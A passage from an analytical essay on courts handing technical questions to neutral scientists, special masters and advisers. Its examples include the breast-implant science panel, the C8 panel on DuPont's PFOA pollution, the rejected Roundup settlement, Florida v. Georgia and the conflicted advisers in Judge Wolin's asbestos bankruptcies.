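He also asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree with the panel's answers. This mattered because a judge who knows only a panel's conclusions cannot tell whether the question is settled or close.

The instructions excluded purely local problems, such as hardening or tenderness around the implant, but allowed the panel to address related issues if it thought them necessary. Pointer told the scientists to apply the standard of proof they normally used in their fields. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers objected that scientists demand more certainty than civil courts do. If the lawyer was right, the panel could have found no scientific basis for a claim even though the evidence made the claim slightly more likely than not to be true.

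### How four scientists divided the work

The panel worked from expert presentations and documents, without doing experiments or examining patients. Business Insurance reported at the time that its members met in Birmingham, Alabama, in July 1997 to hear experts from both sides. The panel ran a second conference itself in Washington. The parties also sent more than 2,000 documents, filling 35 feet of shelf space, before Pointer made them list the most important articles. The scientists searched for more articles but found little that the parties had not already sent.

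Each scientist wrote one chapter of the report, which Pointer received in November 1998.

| Member and field | What the chapter covered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy Kerkvliet, toxicology | Mainly animal studies | Most of the data indicated that implants did not make autoimmune disease more common or more severe |
| Betty Diamond, immunology | Studies of the human immune system | Women with implants did not have general immune abnormalities due to silicone, though many of the studies had poor methods |
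| Barbara Hulka, epidemiology | Disease rates in women with and without implants | No association with any connective tissue disease, separately or combined |
| Peter Tugwell, rheumatology | Symptoms that women and their doctors had reported | No distinctive pattern of symptoms linked to implants, and many of the complaints were common in the general population |

Pointer had planned four separate reports. The four members decided to combine them after each had concluded that the claims had no reliable scientific basis.

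The four experts' agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be. Diamond and Kerkvliet both studied how the immune system responds to foreign substances, dividing the human and animal research between them. Tugwell and Hulka both relied mainly on epidemiological methods, so a flaw in the published studies of women with implants could have affected both their chapters.

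The panel's fields also left gaps. One member thought the panel needed a neurologist or someone who could judge the studies' psychological tests. A polymer chemist reported only after the others had finished. At least one member thought this did not matter, because the panel had found no immune disturbance for chemistry to explain. That reasoning is sound if the immunology was right, but it means the chemist could not help catch a mistake in the immunology. Some plaintiffs' lawyers considered the lack of a chemist fatal to the report.

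### Notes, conversations and a $500 donation

Pointer wanted videotaped testimony that lawyers could play in any trial in the country. The lawyers first questioned the scientists at depositions in February 1999. Each side had up to three hours with each scientist and had to submit its questions in advance. Seeing the questions early gave the scientists time to prepare but made it harder for lawyers to test them with unexpected ones.

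The plaintiffs also wanted the scientists' notes and drafts. The manufacturers argued that these were confidential, as a judge's would be. Pointer disagreed because the scientists were witnesses and would not decide anything. He ordered the scientists to hand over some of the material but protected notes that had little value.

Hooper and colleagues found that the scientists were shocked by how much lawyers could demand to see. One had overwritten each draft because she expected such a request. Another had followed the rules for consulting colleagues, but became reluctant to ask anyone else after she discovered that the parties' lawyers had received the colleagues' names. Legal scrutiny can expose mistakes, but here it also discouraged the conversations in which scientists catch each other's mistakes.

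The depositions led to a larger dispute over financial ties to manufacturers. One panel member had asked manufacturers for money to support a professional conference unrelated to implants, and had disclosed $5,000 from one company but not $500 from another. The member had also received $750 for attending a half-day conference. A statistician who worked on the member's part of the report had other work funded by a foreign subsidiary of one of the manufacturers.

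The plaintiffs asked Pointer to dismiss the whole panel and withdraw its report. He refused in April 1999, the day before the videotaping began. He found the member's work impartial and noted that most of the contacts came after the panel published its report. He had also allowed contact with the companies on other subjects, because banning it would have excluded many of the most qualified academics.

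Pointer was probably right that these sums did not change the report, and three other scientists had reached similar conclusions in their own chapters. But the screening had failed. The form required panel members to report any new conflicts to the selection panel, which no longer existed, and nobody had screened the statistician. The failure could have been serious because an undisclosed payment threatened evidence for thousands of cases at once, rather than one expert's evidence in an ordinary case.

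Pointer let the plaintiffs question the member at length about the payments on the tape. The member had threatened to resign if this happened but eventually answered every question. Pointer blamed a "cultural chasm" between the two professions. Scientists usually criticise the research and think it improper to attack the researcher, while lawyers assume that money may have influenced anyone, perhaps unconsciously.

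### What the report did to the claims

The videotaping took eight days, but the tapes were still not ready in March 2001, and the written report had most of the effect. Lawyers on both sides agreed that juries would rarely see the report, because it was not normally admissible as evidence. Judges cited it, usually along with other scientific reviews, when they excluded the plaintiffs' experts.

Cases settled at about the same rate as before, but for less money, because claims of connective tissue disease had lost most of their value. The remaining plaintiffs planned to emphasise local injuries, which Pointer had left out of his questions. One defence lawyer said the report gave judges who were not scientists "the courage and confidence to rule." That confidence is a benefit if the report was correct. But the remark also suggests that many judges did not review the science independently, so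 an error in the report could have spread easily between courts.

The report was not binding, however. One federal judge refused to let a jury hear the panel's findings, and the jury awarded the plaintiff $10 million. The judge later overturned the verdict because it had no reliable scientific basis.

The national panel cost about $940,000. The lawyers Pointer appointed to represent the scientists, who were unfamiliar with litigation, cost at least another $1.16 million, and editing the tapes cost about $165,000. The total comes to roughly $84 for each of the 27,000 cases. The advisers in Oregon cost $76,000, or nearly $1,100 for each of Jones's 70 cases. A shared answer was far cheaper per case, though some cases had settled before the panel finished.

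### A later review and a different disease

In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a leading American scientific body, published its own review of silicone implants and also found no convincing evidence that they caused connective tissue disease. The committee considered safety more broadly and concluded that local complications, which Pointer's questions did not cover, were the main problem.

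The committee's agreement is good evidence that the panel read the research competently. It is weaker evidence about the disease itself, because the two groups relied on many of the same studies and the committee had access to the panel's report.

In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration reported a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, anaplastic large cell lymphoma. Researchers later confirmed the link. The cancer usually develops in the fluid or scar tissue around the implant. It occurs with both silicone and saline implants, mostly those with a textured surface.

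This does not show that Pointer's panel was wrong, because he had asked about connective tissue disease and immune problems, and an implant can cause a rare lymphoma without causing lupus. The people who selected the panel considered adding a cancer specialist but decided against it, which made sense because the lawsuits were about other diseases. A specialist would probably have missed the lymphoma anyway, because it is too rare to show up clearly in most studies of the kind available in 1998.

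The report did not show that implants were safe. Courts ask about injuries people have already claimed, so a panel may never consider a harm nobody suspects yet. Pointer's invitation to raise related issues was a sensible precaution, but it could not make up for missing data.

### Neutral doctors in asbestos cases

Judge Carl Rubin of Ohio used neutral experts for individual causation. In the asbestos cases of the 1980s, nobody seriously doubted that asbestos could cause disease, but the parties' doctors disagreed about whether a particular worker had an asbestos-related disease. In a 1993 survey of federal judges, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found one judge who routinely appointed a medical expert when the doctors contradicted each other, and they cited an article Rubin co-wrote about the practice.

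Juries agreed with the court's expert in 13 of 16 cases. Juries deciding by coin toss would agree at least that often only about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. As in *Monolithic*, though, agreement does not show that the jurors relied on the neutral expert. They may have reached the same conclusion from the same X-rays and medical records.

A mistake about one worker's lungs need not affect anyone else's claim. But if a court keeps using the same doctor, and that doctor reads X-rays too strictly, the same error may affect every worker's claim. The cost also rises with the number of claims, since each worker needs a separate examination.

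### The C8 panel and DuPont

In a West Virginia case over polluted drinking water, the parties agreed in advance to accept a science panel's answer. Residents had sued DuPont over PFOA (also called C8), a chemical from its Washington Works plant, in a *class action*, where a few people sue on behalf of a larger group. In February 2005, the court approved a settlement that set up the panel to find out which diseases PFOA was linked to.

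*The Science Panel Website* names the C8 Science Panel's members as three epidemiologists, Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland, whom the two sides had chosen jointly. Pointer's scientists had only reviewed other people's research, but this panel did its own research in the affected communities. *DuPont PFOA Lawsuit*, by the legal technology company Tavrn, says that 69,030 people took part in the main health survey in 2005 and 2006. The panel could therefore study many of the people whose claims depended on its answers.

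The settlement also set the level of certainty required of the C8 Science Panel. The panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link" between PFOA and a disease, meaning that a connection among class members was more likely than not. This is close to the standard of proof in civil courts, so it avoided the mismatch that one of the plaintiffs' lawyers had complained about in the implant cases.

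The C8 Science Panel reported its findings between December 2011 and October 2012. Its *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) found probable links to kidney and testicular cancer but to no other cancer it considered. The panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Autoimmune Disease* (2012) found a probable link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but not to rheumatoid arthritis, lupus, type 1 diabetes, Crohn's disease or multiple sclerosis. The other three probable links were to thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy.

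DuPont had agreed that when a class member sued, it would not dispute that PFOA could cause any of the diseases on the list. It then tried to interpret this agreement narrowly. According to the law firm Cory Watson, Judge Edmund Sargus of Ohio, who handled the later federal cases, ruled that plaintiffs did not have to prove that their own dose was high enough for the finding to apply to them. The definition of a probable link supports his reading, because it refers to the whole class. Plaintiffs still had to show that PFOA had caused their own illness.

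The agreement also took away class members' right to sue DuPont over any disease not on the list. HPCBD's *The C8 Science Panel*, a page by lawyers for the class, says that the panel "definitively excluded" a link to every other disease. This overstates the science, because finding that a link is not more likely than not does not show that there is none. Under the settlement, however, either conclusion would have ended the right to sue.

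Later reviews mostly support the list, but more strongly for some diseases than others. In 2022 the National Academies reviewed PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. They found sufficient evidence of an association with kidney cancer and unhealthy cholesterol levels, but only limited evidence for the other four diseases. They also found sufficient evidence of a weaker antibody response and reduced growth before birth, which are not on the panel's list. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans. It relied mainly on animal studies and evidence about how the chemical acts in the body, and considered the evidence from human cancer rates limited.

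These reviews used different standards, so they do not show that the panel made a mistake, but the outcome can depend heavily on the standard. A panel that demanded firmer evidence in 2012 might have listed two diseases instead of six, and people with testicular cancer would have had no claim.

Residents in the class also had to wait about seven years for the study to end before they could sue, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dupont case*. More than 3,500 injury claims followed, and the companies settled them for $670.7 million in February 2017, twelve years after the agreement that created the panel. Someone who was already seriously ill in 2005 may have died before receiving any money.

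### The Roundup panel that never met

In 2020 Monsanto tried to use a similar panel to settle future claims over its weedkiller Roundup. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, had agreed to pay nearly $11 billion towards resolving the litigation. BNN Bloomberg's *Bayer to retool plan for resolving future Roundup cancer suits* reports that this included $1.25 billion for people who might sue later. Agri-Pulse's *Settlement of potential future Roundup claims to be re-examined* describes a five-member panel that would decide whether Roundup could cause non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

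Bayer would choose two of the panel's five members, according to *Bayer backs away from plan to contain future Roundup cancer claims* by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against the company. If the panel found no causal link, nobody in the class could sue over that disease.

The settlement needed approval from Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 214* (2020) sets out his doubts:

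- He questioned whether judges and juries could lawfully hand general causation to a panel of scientists, even if both sides agreed.
- He did not see what the class would gain. Juries had been finding for plaintiffs and awarding large sums, so he asked why anyone would exchange a jury trial for this process.
- The science could change. He imagined a panel that clears Roundup in 2023, a reliable new study in 2028 that undermines its conclusion, and a user who learns in 2030 that he has cancer. The panel's answer would still bind that person, who had merely failed to opt out ten years earlier.
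- Many class members would never hear about the settlement or be able to consider it properly. He gave the example of a migrant farmworker.

The third objection applies almost as well to the C8 agreement, which also fixed the consequences of one panel's findings. But the C8 residents lived around a known source of pollution, and many took part in the research. The Roundup class included people all over the country who did not yet have cancer and had no reason to follow the lawsuit. Consent is a much weaker justification for a binding answer when many of the people bound by it do not know they have agreed.

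The lawyers withdrew the plan in July 2020, two days after some of these objections became public, and returned with a weaker version. JURIST's *Federal judge rejects proposed settlement plan in Roundup cancer class action* (2021) reports that a seven-member panel would now only give an opinion. Class members could still sue, but they would give up punitive damages, and the panel's opinion would be part of the evidence at their trials. Limiting the panel to an opinion removed the main constitutional problem and allowed a jury to prefer newer research.

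In *Pretrial Order No. 235* (2021), Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still refused to approve the settlement. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Judge Chhabria Again Turns Down Effort to Settle Bayer Monsanto Roundup* quotes his reasoning about the panel. He thought the concession looked small at first, provided the court could keep the panel fair. But he reasoned that Monsanto wanted a panel because it had lost "the 'battle of the experts' in three trials." Juries were favouring the plaintiffs on causation, and he thought an opinion from a court-endorsed panel could greatly reduce the plaintiffs' chances of winning.

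Chhabria treated a fair and neutral opinion as a drawback because his job was to protect people who were not in court, not to decide whether Roundup causes cancer. The chance that a jury would find for them was worth money, whether or not the jury was right about the science.

The timing probably also helps explain why DuPont's opponents could accept a panel and Monsanto's could not. In 2005 neither side in West Virginia knew what the research would find, so both could hope to gain from it. By 2021 the Roundup plaintiffs had already won jury trials, and they had much more to lose from a neutral answer than Monsanto did.

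## How judges review delegated findings, and how often they follow them

Judge Chhabria expected jurors to give great weight to a court-endorsed panel. The available evidence suggests that judges follow an outsider's findings most of the time, although they should be harder to sway because they can check the findings and reject them. The rules for this review are fairly strict, at least for special masters.

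### From the master's report to the judge's ruling

A special master files a report with the court and sends a copy to each party. Under the current Rule 53(f) (reproduced on the website CustomsMobile), the parties have 21 days to object or to ask the judge to adopt or change the report, unless the judge sets a different deadline. Before 2003 they had only ten days, which the rule's drafters thought might be too short for a complex report. The judge must give the parties a chance to be heard and can then adopt the report, modify it, reject all or part of it, or send it back to the master with instructions. The U.S. Court of International Trade has the same procedure in its rules.

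The judge can do all of this on paper. According to the official notes to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, written arguments are enough when the judge hears no live testimony, and the master should supply the parts of the record that the master considers relevant to the report. The master therefore helps choose the material the judge will use to check the master's work. The parties can point to other parts of the record or ask to add new evidence, but they have to notice that something is missing.

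How closely the judge looks depends on the kind of ruling.

| What the master decided | Default review | Can the standard change? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | De novo, if a party objects | Yes. With the judge's approval, the parties can agree to clear-error review. They can also agree to make the findings final if they consented to the master's appointment or the master handles pretrial or post-trial matters |
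| Law | De novo, if a party objects | No |
| Procedure, such as the schedule for a hearing | The judge steps in only if the master abused the discretion that the job allows | Yes. The order of reference can set another standard |

Suppose a master finds that 400 of the 1,000 parts in a shipment were defective. The judge reads the test results and thinks 300 is more likely, although 400 is a reasonable reading. The judge leaves the figure at 400 under clear-error review but changes it to 300 under de novo review.

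### Why the standard changed in 2003

Until 2003, federal judges in nonjury cases reviewed a master's factual findings only for clear error. Whitehair (2016) explains how this standard changed in *Research on Fed. R. Civ. P. 53 from subcommittee member Greg Whitehair*, a memo for a committee considering Colorado's version of the rule. The federal drafters first published two proposals. One made de novo review the default for all facts but let the judge choose clear-error review in the order of reference. The other required de novo review only for "substantive" facts.

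Both proposals responded to a worry among appeals judges that federal judges should not, and perhaps could not, hand fact-finding to people without Article III protections. The parties' consent would largely solve this problem, but not when one of them opposed the appointment. The drafters therefore settled on a third version, in which the judge can't weaken the review of facts unless the parties agree. Even after approving such an agreement, the judge can withdraw approval and decide the facts afresh.

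Some people asked why anyone would pay for a master if one unhappy party could force the judge to redo everything. According to Whitehair, the drafters replied that many issues would drop out and that parties would agree to lighter review of minor facts. He thinks the second expectation was perhaps naive.

Two judges in the Federal Judicial Center's 2000 study drew opposite lessons about how closely to check a master's work. One, who had reviewed a master's findings on individual claims de novo and had to redo some of the work, told Willging and colleagues that he would have preferred clear-error review. The other, whom an appeals court had reversed, wished he had looked more carefully at every step leading to the master's final report. Both complaints are reasonable, because a judge who rechecks everything saves little time by appointing a master, while one who reads only the conclusions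 may miss a mistake in an earlier step.

### What objections catch, and what they miss

Objections make the judge's job much easier. A report may contain hundreds of findings, and the losing side on each has a strong reason to look for mistakes. If the parties dispute only six, the judge can spend their time on those. The objecting party should also explain what is wrong with each finding, so the judge can assess a specific criticism instead of searching for errors.

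If nobody objects, the judge may adopt the report or disregard it. According to the notes to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge may still decide the facts and the law de novo, and may excuse a late objection. But the rule does not require the judge to examine a finding that nobody has challenged, and a busy judge has little reason to do so.

This works well when a mistake hurts one party, that party notices it, and correcting it is worth the cost. It works less well for other mistakes:

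- Both sides' experts may share an assumption that turns out to be false.
- A party may notice a small error but decide that it is not worth paying lawyers to argue about.
- The mistake may hurt somebody who is not in court, such as a competitor who needs to know what a patent covers.
- One side may be unable to afford an expert who could find the problem.

A master can catch some errors earlier by circulating a draft, which the official notes suggest may be helpful. The parties can then correct a misunderstanding, if they notice it, before the master has publicly committed to a conclusion.

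In the 2000 study, Willging and colleagues had information about 38 initial reports to judges and found that the judges had formally reviewed and acted on 24 of them. Adding later reports from the same cases brought the total to 58.

| What the judge did | Findings of fact | Conclusions of law | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted or accepted | 25 reports | 20 reports | 30 reports |
| Modified | 3 | 3 | 9 |
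| Rejected | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Some reports appear more than once in this table because they contained both findings and recommendations. Judges changed recommendations more often than factual findings, which makes sense because recommendations often involve the kind of choices judges routinely make. The old clear-error rule probably also discouraged them from changing factual findings. Even so, stricter review does not seem to have made adoption unusual, since judges in the later patent study adopted 22 of 28 reports unchanged.

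### An opinion to weigh, with no report to adopt

A court-appointed expert's opinion is evidence to weigh, and it does not go through this review process. The losing side challenges it through cross-examination and its own experts instead of filing objections within 21 days. The judge can disbelieve the expert without formally rejecting the opinion.

In theory, this leaves the judge freer than a master's report does, but it can be hard to tell whether a judge weighed an expert's opinion or simply accepted it. In the *Altai* software case, one company complained on appeal that the trial judge had relied too heavily on Randall Davis. Willging and Joe Cecil explain in a chapter for judges that the appeals court rejected the complaint because the trial judge had reviewed Davis's findings and made the final decision himself. That is the right legal test, but almost any judge who writes a reasoned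 opinion can pass it.

A judge can more easily check an expert who answers a narrow question and gives a simple reason. In *Renaud v. Martin Marietta*, a case from the same chapter, people living near a factory said its chemicals had contaminated their drinking water. Their experts estimated eleven years of exposure from one measurement taken two years after the last alleged exposure. The judge appointed an expert in geochemistry and hydrology to say whether scientists would accept this method. The expert said they would not, because one measurement is not enough to estimate eleven years of releases.

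The judge excluded the estimate and, with no other evidence of exposure, ruled for the company. The residents never got to depose the expert, but the appeals court thought that was acceptable because she was closer to a technical adviser than to a witness. Her explanation was unusually easy to assess, because a judge with no training in hydrology can understand why one late measurement is a poor guide to eleven years. The lack of questioning therefore probably mattered less than it would in most cases.

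### Fifty-eight judges describe what happened

The best evidence on how often judges follow neutral experts comes from a 1993 study by Cecil and Willging for the Federal Judicial Center. They sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 answered. Eighty-six had appointed an expert under Rule 706, 45 of them only once. The researchers reached 73 of the 86 by telephone but dropped five who had mainly relied on another legal power, leaving 68 interviews of about half an hour each.

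Fifty-eight judges answered a question about whether the disputed issue had been resolved "in a manner consistent with the advice or testimony of the 706 expert."

| Answer | Judges |
|---|---|
| The outcome was consistent with the expert's advice or testimony | 51 |
| The outcome was not consistent with it | 2 |
| The expert had explained the technical issues but gave no advice | 2 |
| The judge combined the expert's information with other information to resolve the issue | 3 |

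88% of the outcomes were consistent with what the expert had said. Both of the inconsistent ones came from trials without a jury, where the judge relied on a legal analysis separate from the technical question, so neither is a clear example of a judge rejecting the expert's science. One judge chose a different remedy but still found the expert's analysis of the alternative useful. The other ruled that the plaintiff had not met its burden of proof.

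The 51 consistent outcomes also don't all mean that the judge deferred to the expert. Twenty-one of these judges volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or even the most important one. Seven of the 21 were describing cases that settled after the expert reported, and they believed the settlement fitted the report. The other 14 said the expert had helped them understand the rest of the evidence. In three of those cases, the judge had doubted one party's expert until the neutral expert agreed. In a bankruptcy case, the judge adopted a business restructuring plan that the neutral expert had proposed and the parties had revised.

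The judges offered these comments without being asked, so 21 is probably a minimum. Some of the other 30 may have relied on other evidence without mentioning it.

Cross-examination, which should have exposed weak opinions, seems to have been mild. Of the 20 judges whose experts had testified at a trial or hearing, 15 said explicitly that at least one party had cross-examined the expert. None suggested that the expert was "the least bit ruffled". Lawyers took formal depositions in only about a quarter of the cases. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not ask directly how tough the questioning was. Lawyers may have been reluctant to attack someone the judge had chosen, or may have found little to attack.

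The losing side can find it very hard to challenge such an expert successfully. One lawyer in the 2000 study told Willging and colleagues that he could not convince the judge or the arbitrators that a neutral expert might be mistaken. In another case, even the lawyer whose client had benefited thought the expert would essentially decide the issues the judge had asked about.

The 2000 study assessed experts' influence from court records instead of asking judges, and found less of it overall. It included only five experts appointed to testify under Rule 706. The researchers thought three had influenced the outcome substantially, one moderately, and one not at all. The last testified to a jury, which reached the opposite conclusion. Five cases are too few to overturn the 1993 result.

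### Do jurors defer to the label?

Most outcomes in the 1993 study did not involve juries. Judges told Willging and Cecil about twelve jury trials, and they usually thought the neutral expert had dominated. Two judges were unsure how much the expert had mattered, and in a third case the jury had awarded a sum between the neutral expert's figure and that of a party's expert. In another case, a court-appointed doctor had examined many workers who blamed their working conditions for their injuries. The jury agreed with the doctor about every worker, finding for some and against others. Juries in Judge Rubin's asbestos cases had also agreed with the court's expert 13 times out of 16.

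Nancy Brekke and colleagues tested this kind of deference in a 1991 laboratory experiment, *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, which compared how mock jurors responded to an expert appointed by the court and one called by a party. According to Willging and Cecil, the jurors gave the court's expert no more weight, and they cited this result as a reason not to overstate their own findings.

Other experiments they cite also suggest that experts influence jurors without controlling them. In a 1980 study by Elizabeth Loftus, adding a summary of expert evidence about the unreliability of eyewitnesses reduced guilty verdicts from 57% to 39%.

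The experiment and the interviews measured different things, so both could be right. Brekke and colleagues studied whether being appointed by the court gives an expert more influence. In a real trial, a neutral expert often agrees with one side's expert, which leaves the other side's expert outnumbered. Jurors might then follow the majority even if they don't care who appointed each expert. Judges also appoint neutral experts mainly in cases that are unusually hard to decide without one.

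The experiment doesn't show whether judges defer to the experts they appoint. This is a serious gap, because only about a fifth of the court testimony in the 1993 study was given to juries. Unlike a mock juror hearing a stranger testify, judges pick the expert, may talk to them in private and often come to admire them. One judge called his expert "probably the most wonderful man I ever met."

Judges differed on what to tell real jurors. Two warned jurors not to give the expert extra weight for being court-appointed, and two others said they would stop lawyers from mentioning the appointment. If the experiment is right, hiding the appointment may make little difference. But it would keep jurors from learning that neither side hired the expert, which is a good reason to trust that witness more than another.

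### Why agreement is not accuracy

The 88% figure measures only how often outcomes matched the experts' advice, and it could be high for several reasons even if the advice was not especially good.

The most important reason judges follow appointed experts is how they choose the cases. Willging and Cecil looked at 36 judges who had used Rule 706 once. Half said that one or both parties had failed to offer credible expert testimony, which often left the judge with nothing reliable on the technical question. Judges also appointed experts when the parties' experts contradicted each other and the judge couldn't choose between them. When other evidence is missing or evenly balanced, almost any clear opinion will settle the question. Willging and Cecil point out that if judges decided against the experts they appointed, one would wonder why they had needed them.

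The outcomes also come from judges describing their own decisions, sometimes from memory. A judge who went to the trouble of finding an expert may be inclined to remember the appointment as a success. Each judge also decided what counted as consistent. If an expert estimated damages at $2 million and the parties settled for $1.4 million, one judge might call that consistent and another might not.

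Finally, these cases have no verified answers, because nobody went back and established independently whether the chemical caused cancer or the accounts were wrong.

A made-up example shows how little we can learn from the agreement rate. It has two groups of 100 cases, and each case has a yes-or-no technical question. In the first group, the experts are usually right and the judges catch some of their mistakes. In the second, the experts are wrong much more often and the judges can't spot the mistakes.

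| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Expert is right | 80 cases | 60 cases |
| Judge follows a right answer | 76 | 53 |
| Judge follows a wrong answer | 12 of 20 | 35 of 40 |
| Total cases in which the judge follows the expert | 88 | 88 |
| Cases in which the judge reaches the right answer | 84 | 58 |

(The last row includes the cases in which the judge was right to reject the expert: eight in the first group and five in the second.)

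Both groups have the same agreement rate as the 1993 study, but the judges in the first group reach the right answer far more often. To tell the groups apart, we would need to know how often judges follow experts who are right and how often they follow experts who are wrong. A good reviewer follows experts much more often when they are right. Judges in the second group follow experts at almost the same rate whether they are right or wrong, so their review adds nearly nothing.

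None of this means the experts in the study were bad. A judge who regularly overruled neutral scientists on scientific questions would be more worrying than one who rarely did. I suspect most of the experts improved on what the judge had before, particularly when the parties had offered nothing credible, but the study doesn't provide enough evidence to confirm this.

### Two masters and a river

*Florida v. Georgia* shows this review in much more detail. Florida claimed that Georgia took too much water from a shared river system, harming wildlife along the Apalachicola River and helping to destroy the oyster fishery in the bay at its mouth. One state can sue another directly in the Supreme Court, which then appoints a special master to gather the evidence and recommend a result. The Court explained in its 2021 opinion that it must "conduct an independent review of the record" and that it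 takes final responsibility for the decision. Rule 53 doesn't govern this review.

The case is useful to study because the Court reviewed two masters' reports, disagreed with the first and agreed with the second, and published its reasons both times. Most trial judges record much less about how they checked a master's work.

The first master, Ralph Lancaster, recommended that Florida should lose because the Court could not order the Army Corps of Engineers, which runs dams on the river system, to let more water through. The Corps was not a party to the case. Ballotpedia's *Florida v. Georgia* quotes his conclusion that Florida had not proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that limiting Georgia's share would repair the harm.

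In 2018 the Supreme Court disagreed with Lancaster by five votes to four. The majority thought he had demanded too much proof, at that stage, that a remedy would work. It sent the case back for findings on several questions he had not fully resolved. LexBlog lists three of them: whether Georgia had seriously injured Florida, how much more water would reach the Apalachicola if Georgia used less, and how much the extra water would help.

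Lancaster retired soon afterwards, and the Court appointed Paul Kelly, a federal appeals judge. After more written and oral argument, Kelly wrote an 81-page report that also recommended ruling against Florida, but for several different reasons. One was that Florida had not proved that Georgia's water use had seriously harmed the oysters or the river's plants and animals.

The two masters seemed to contradict each other about harm. According to George Washington Law Review's *Florida v. Georgia*, Florida relied on Lancaster's statement that the state had suffered "real harm", while Kelly found no harm from Georgia's consumption. Georgia replied that Kelly had done what the Court asked by evaluating evidence that Lancaster had left unresolved. If so, the two masters were answering slightly different questions. Still, the contrast shows that a single report can make a finding look more settled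 than it is, since Kelly's conclusion would have looked less open to dispute without Lancaster's report.

The Court ruled unanimously for Georgia in April 2021, only 38 days after oral argument, as Lara Fowler notes on the legal news site SCOTUSblog. Even so, the opinion works through the evidence itself rather than just accepting Kelly's report. Florida argued that Georgia used too much water, so less fresh water reached the bay, the bay became saltier, predators that like salt water moved in, and the oysters died. According to the legal archive Oyez's summary of the opinion, the evidence showed at most that salt and predators had contributed to the collapse, not that Georgia's overuse had caused the increase in either.

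On the river's wildlife, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Special Master Kelly's finding of "a complete lack of evidence" that any species had suffered or would suffer serious injury from Georgia's alleged overconsumption. The justices could check this finding without being marine biologists, because they only had to see that one step in Florida's argument lacked support. They also didn't have to endorse everything Kelly wrote, because he had given several independent reasons for ruling against Florida and the Court needed only one, the lack of proof that Georgia had caused serious harm.

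The 2018 disagreement fits the pattern in the 1993 interviews. The Court overruled Lancaster on how much proof the law required, a question judges routinely answer, and later agreed with Kelly about the scientific evidence. Kelly may simply have been right, but judges can also find a mistake in a legal standard more easily than in a model of how salt moves through a bay.

Few delegated findings get nearly this much attention. The two states could afford scientists and lawyers to challenge each report, and nine justices considered the objections. A busy trial judge has to review a master's report alone or perhaps with a law clerk.

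Even this review did not establish what harmed the oysters. In the 2021 opinion, Justice Barrett acknowledged that scientists were still debating the cause and said the Court was not trying to settle it. The justices decided that Florida had not met a demanding standard of proof. Georgia's water use could still have done some of the damage, so we cannot tell from the final judgment which master understood the river better.

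## When delegated findings were biased, captured or wrong

In *Florida v. Georgia*, the justices could check each master's conclusions because they had his report and the evidence behind it. Review is much harder when the judge or the parties can't see the problem. An outsider may have a stake in the answer before starting work, or one side may secretly take over the work. The job may also change without anyone saying so, or the outsider may make a mistake in the analysis. Courts have dealt with all four problems, though in several of the cases nobody established that the outsider's answer was wrong.

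### Two advisers with clients elsewhere

In December 2001 Judge Alfred Wolin of New Jersey took charge of the bankruptcies of five companies facing asbestos claims, including Owens Corning, W.R. Grace and USG. People with asbestos diseases were competing with banks and other creditors for limited funds. Wolin called himself an asbestos "neophyte", so he appointed five advisers with experience of such cases, including a law professor and several retired state judges. They were not special masters, court-appointed experts or law clerks, and the rules for those roles did not clearly apply to them.

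One of the five, Judson Hamlin, already represented people with claims against G-I Holdings in a separate asbestos bankruptcy, including people who had been exposed to asbestos but had not yet fallen ill. Within a month of Wolin's appointments, Hamlin asked to hire another of the advisers, David Gross, as his local lawyer in the G-I case. The two men had a duty there to get as much money as possible for the claimants, while Wolin's cases required them to be neutral on many of the same questions, such as how to estimate the value of future claims.

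The Third Circuit's *In Re Kensington International Ltd* (2004) describes how much influence the advisers had. They taught Wolin the subject in four private meetings, and Hamlin drafted opinions for him in all five bankruptcies. Their bills showed more than 325 hours of private meetings with lawyers for various parties, many of them in restaurants or at law firms. At one early teaching session, a lawyer for asbestos victims called an expert who had worked for USG "a charlatan", and USG had no chance to reply.

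A creditor discovered the conflict by accident. In September 2003, somebody showed a court opinion from the G-I Holdings case to Mark Brodsky, a portfolio manager for the parent companies of an Owens Corning creditor. He noticed Gross's name in the list of lawyers, looked further and found that Hamlin was involved too. The creditor asked for Wolin's removal about two weeks later, when the advisers had been in place for 21 months.

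Wolin had known about the conflict almost from the start but never told the parties. USG found out in January 2002 and warned him that an unhappy party might later use it to attack a reorganisation plan. USG then took no action until creditors had asked for his removal.

In May 2004 the appeals court voted two to one to remove Wolin from three of the five bankruptcies. It found no sign that he was biased, but the legal test was whether a reasonable person who knew all the facts might question his impartiality. Wolin thought this person should understand asbestos bankruptcies. The court chose an ordinary layperson instead, because legal insiders get used to conflicts of interest that would worry other people.

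The most suspicious episode concerned Owens Corning. In November 2002 Wolin discussed the company's draft plan privately with Gross and two other advisers, and two days later he announced that he did not favour it. The asbestos claimants supported the company's next plan. This sequence could easily be a coincidence, since a judge may have good reasons to dislike a plan. The creditors' lawyer admitted that he had no "signed, sealed confession". One adviser had taken notes, but they were under seal and the judges found them hard to read.

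Hamlin had tried to manage the conflict himself. He said he would have refused any assignment about the deadline for personal injury claims, because he was working on the same issue in the other case. He also testified that the advisers had not discussed a deadline with Wolin. Gross couldn't remember whether they had, and the other three advisers said they had.

Judge Julio Fuentes dissented. He pointed out that the two men were dividing a different pool of money in the other case, and that anyone who knows asbestos law will have opinions about it. He also found it telling that nobody had asked the court to undo Wolin's earlier rulings. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *District Court Judge Disqualified from Asbestos-related Bankruptcy Cases* quotes him calling the requests "litigious gamesmanship". Fuentes was right that a court can't find an expert without opinions. But Hamlin and Gross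 also had a duty to clients who would benefit from particular answers, and the creditors alleged that, in the other bankruptcy, the two had cited rulings from Wolin's cases.

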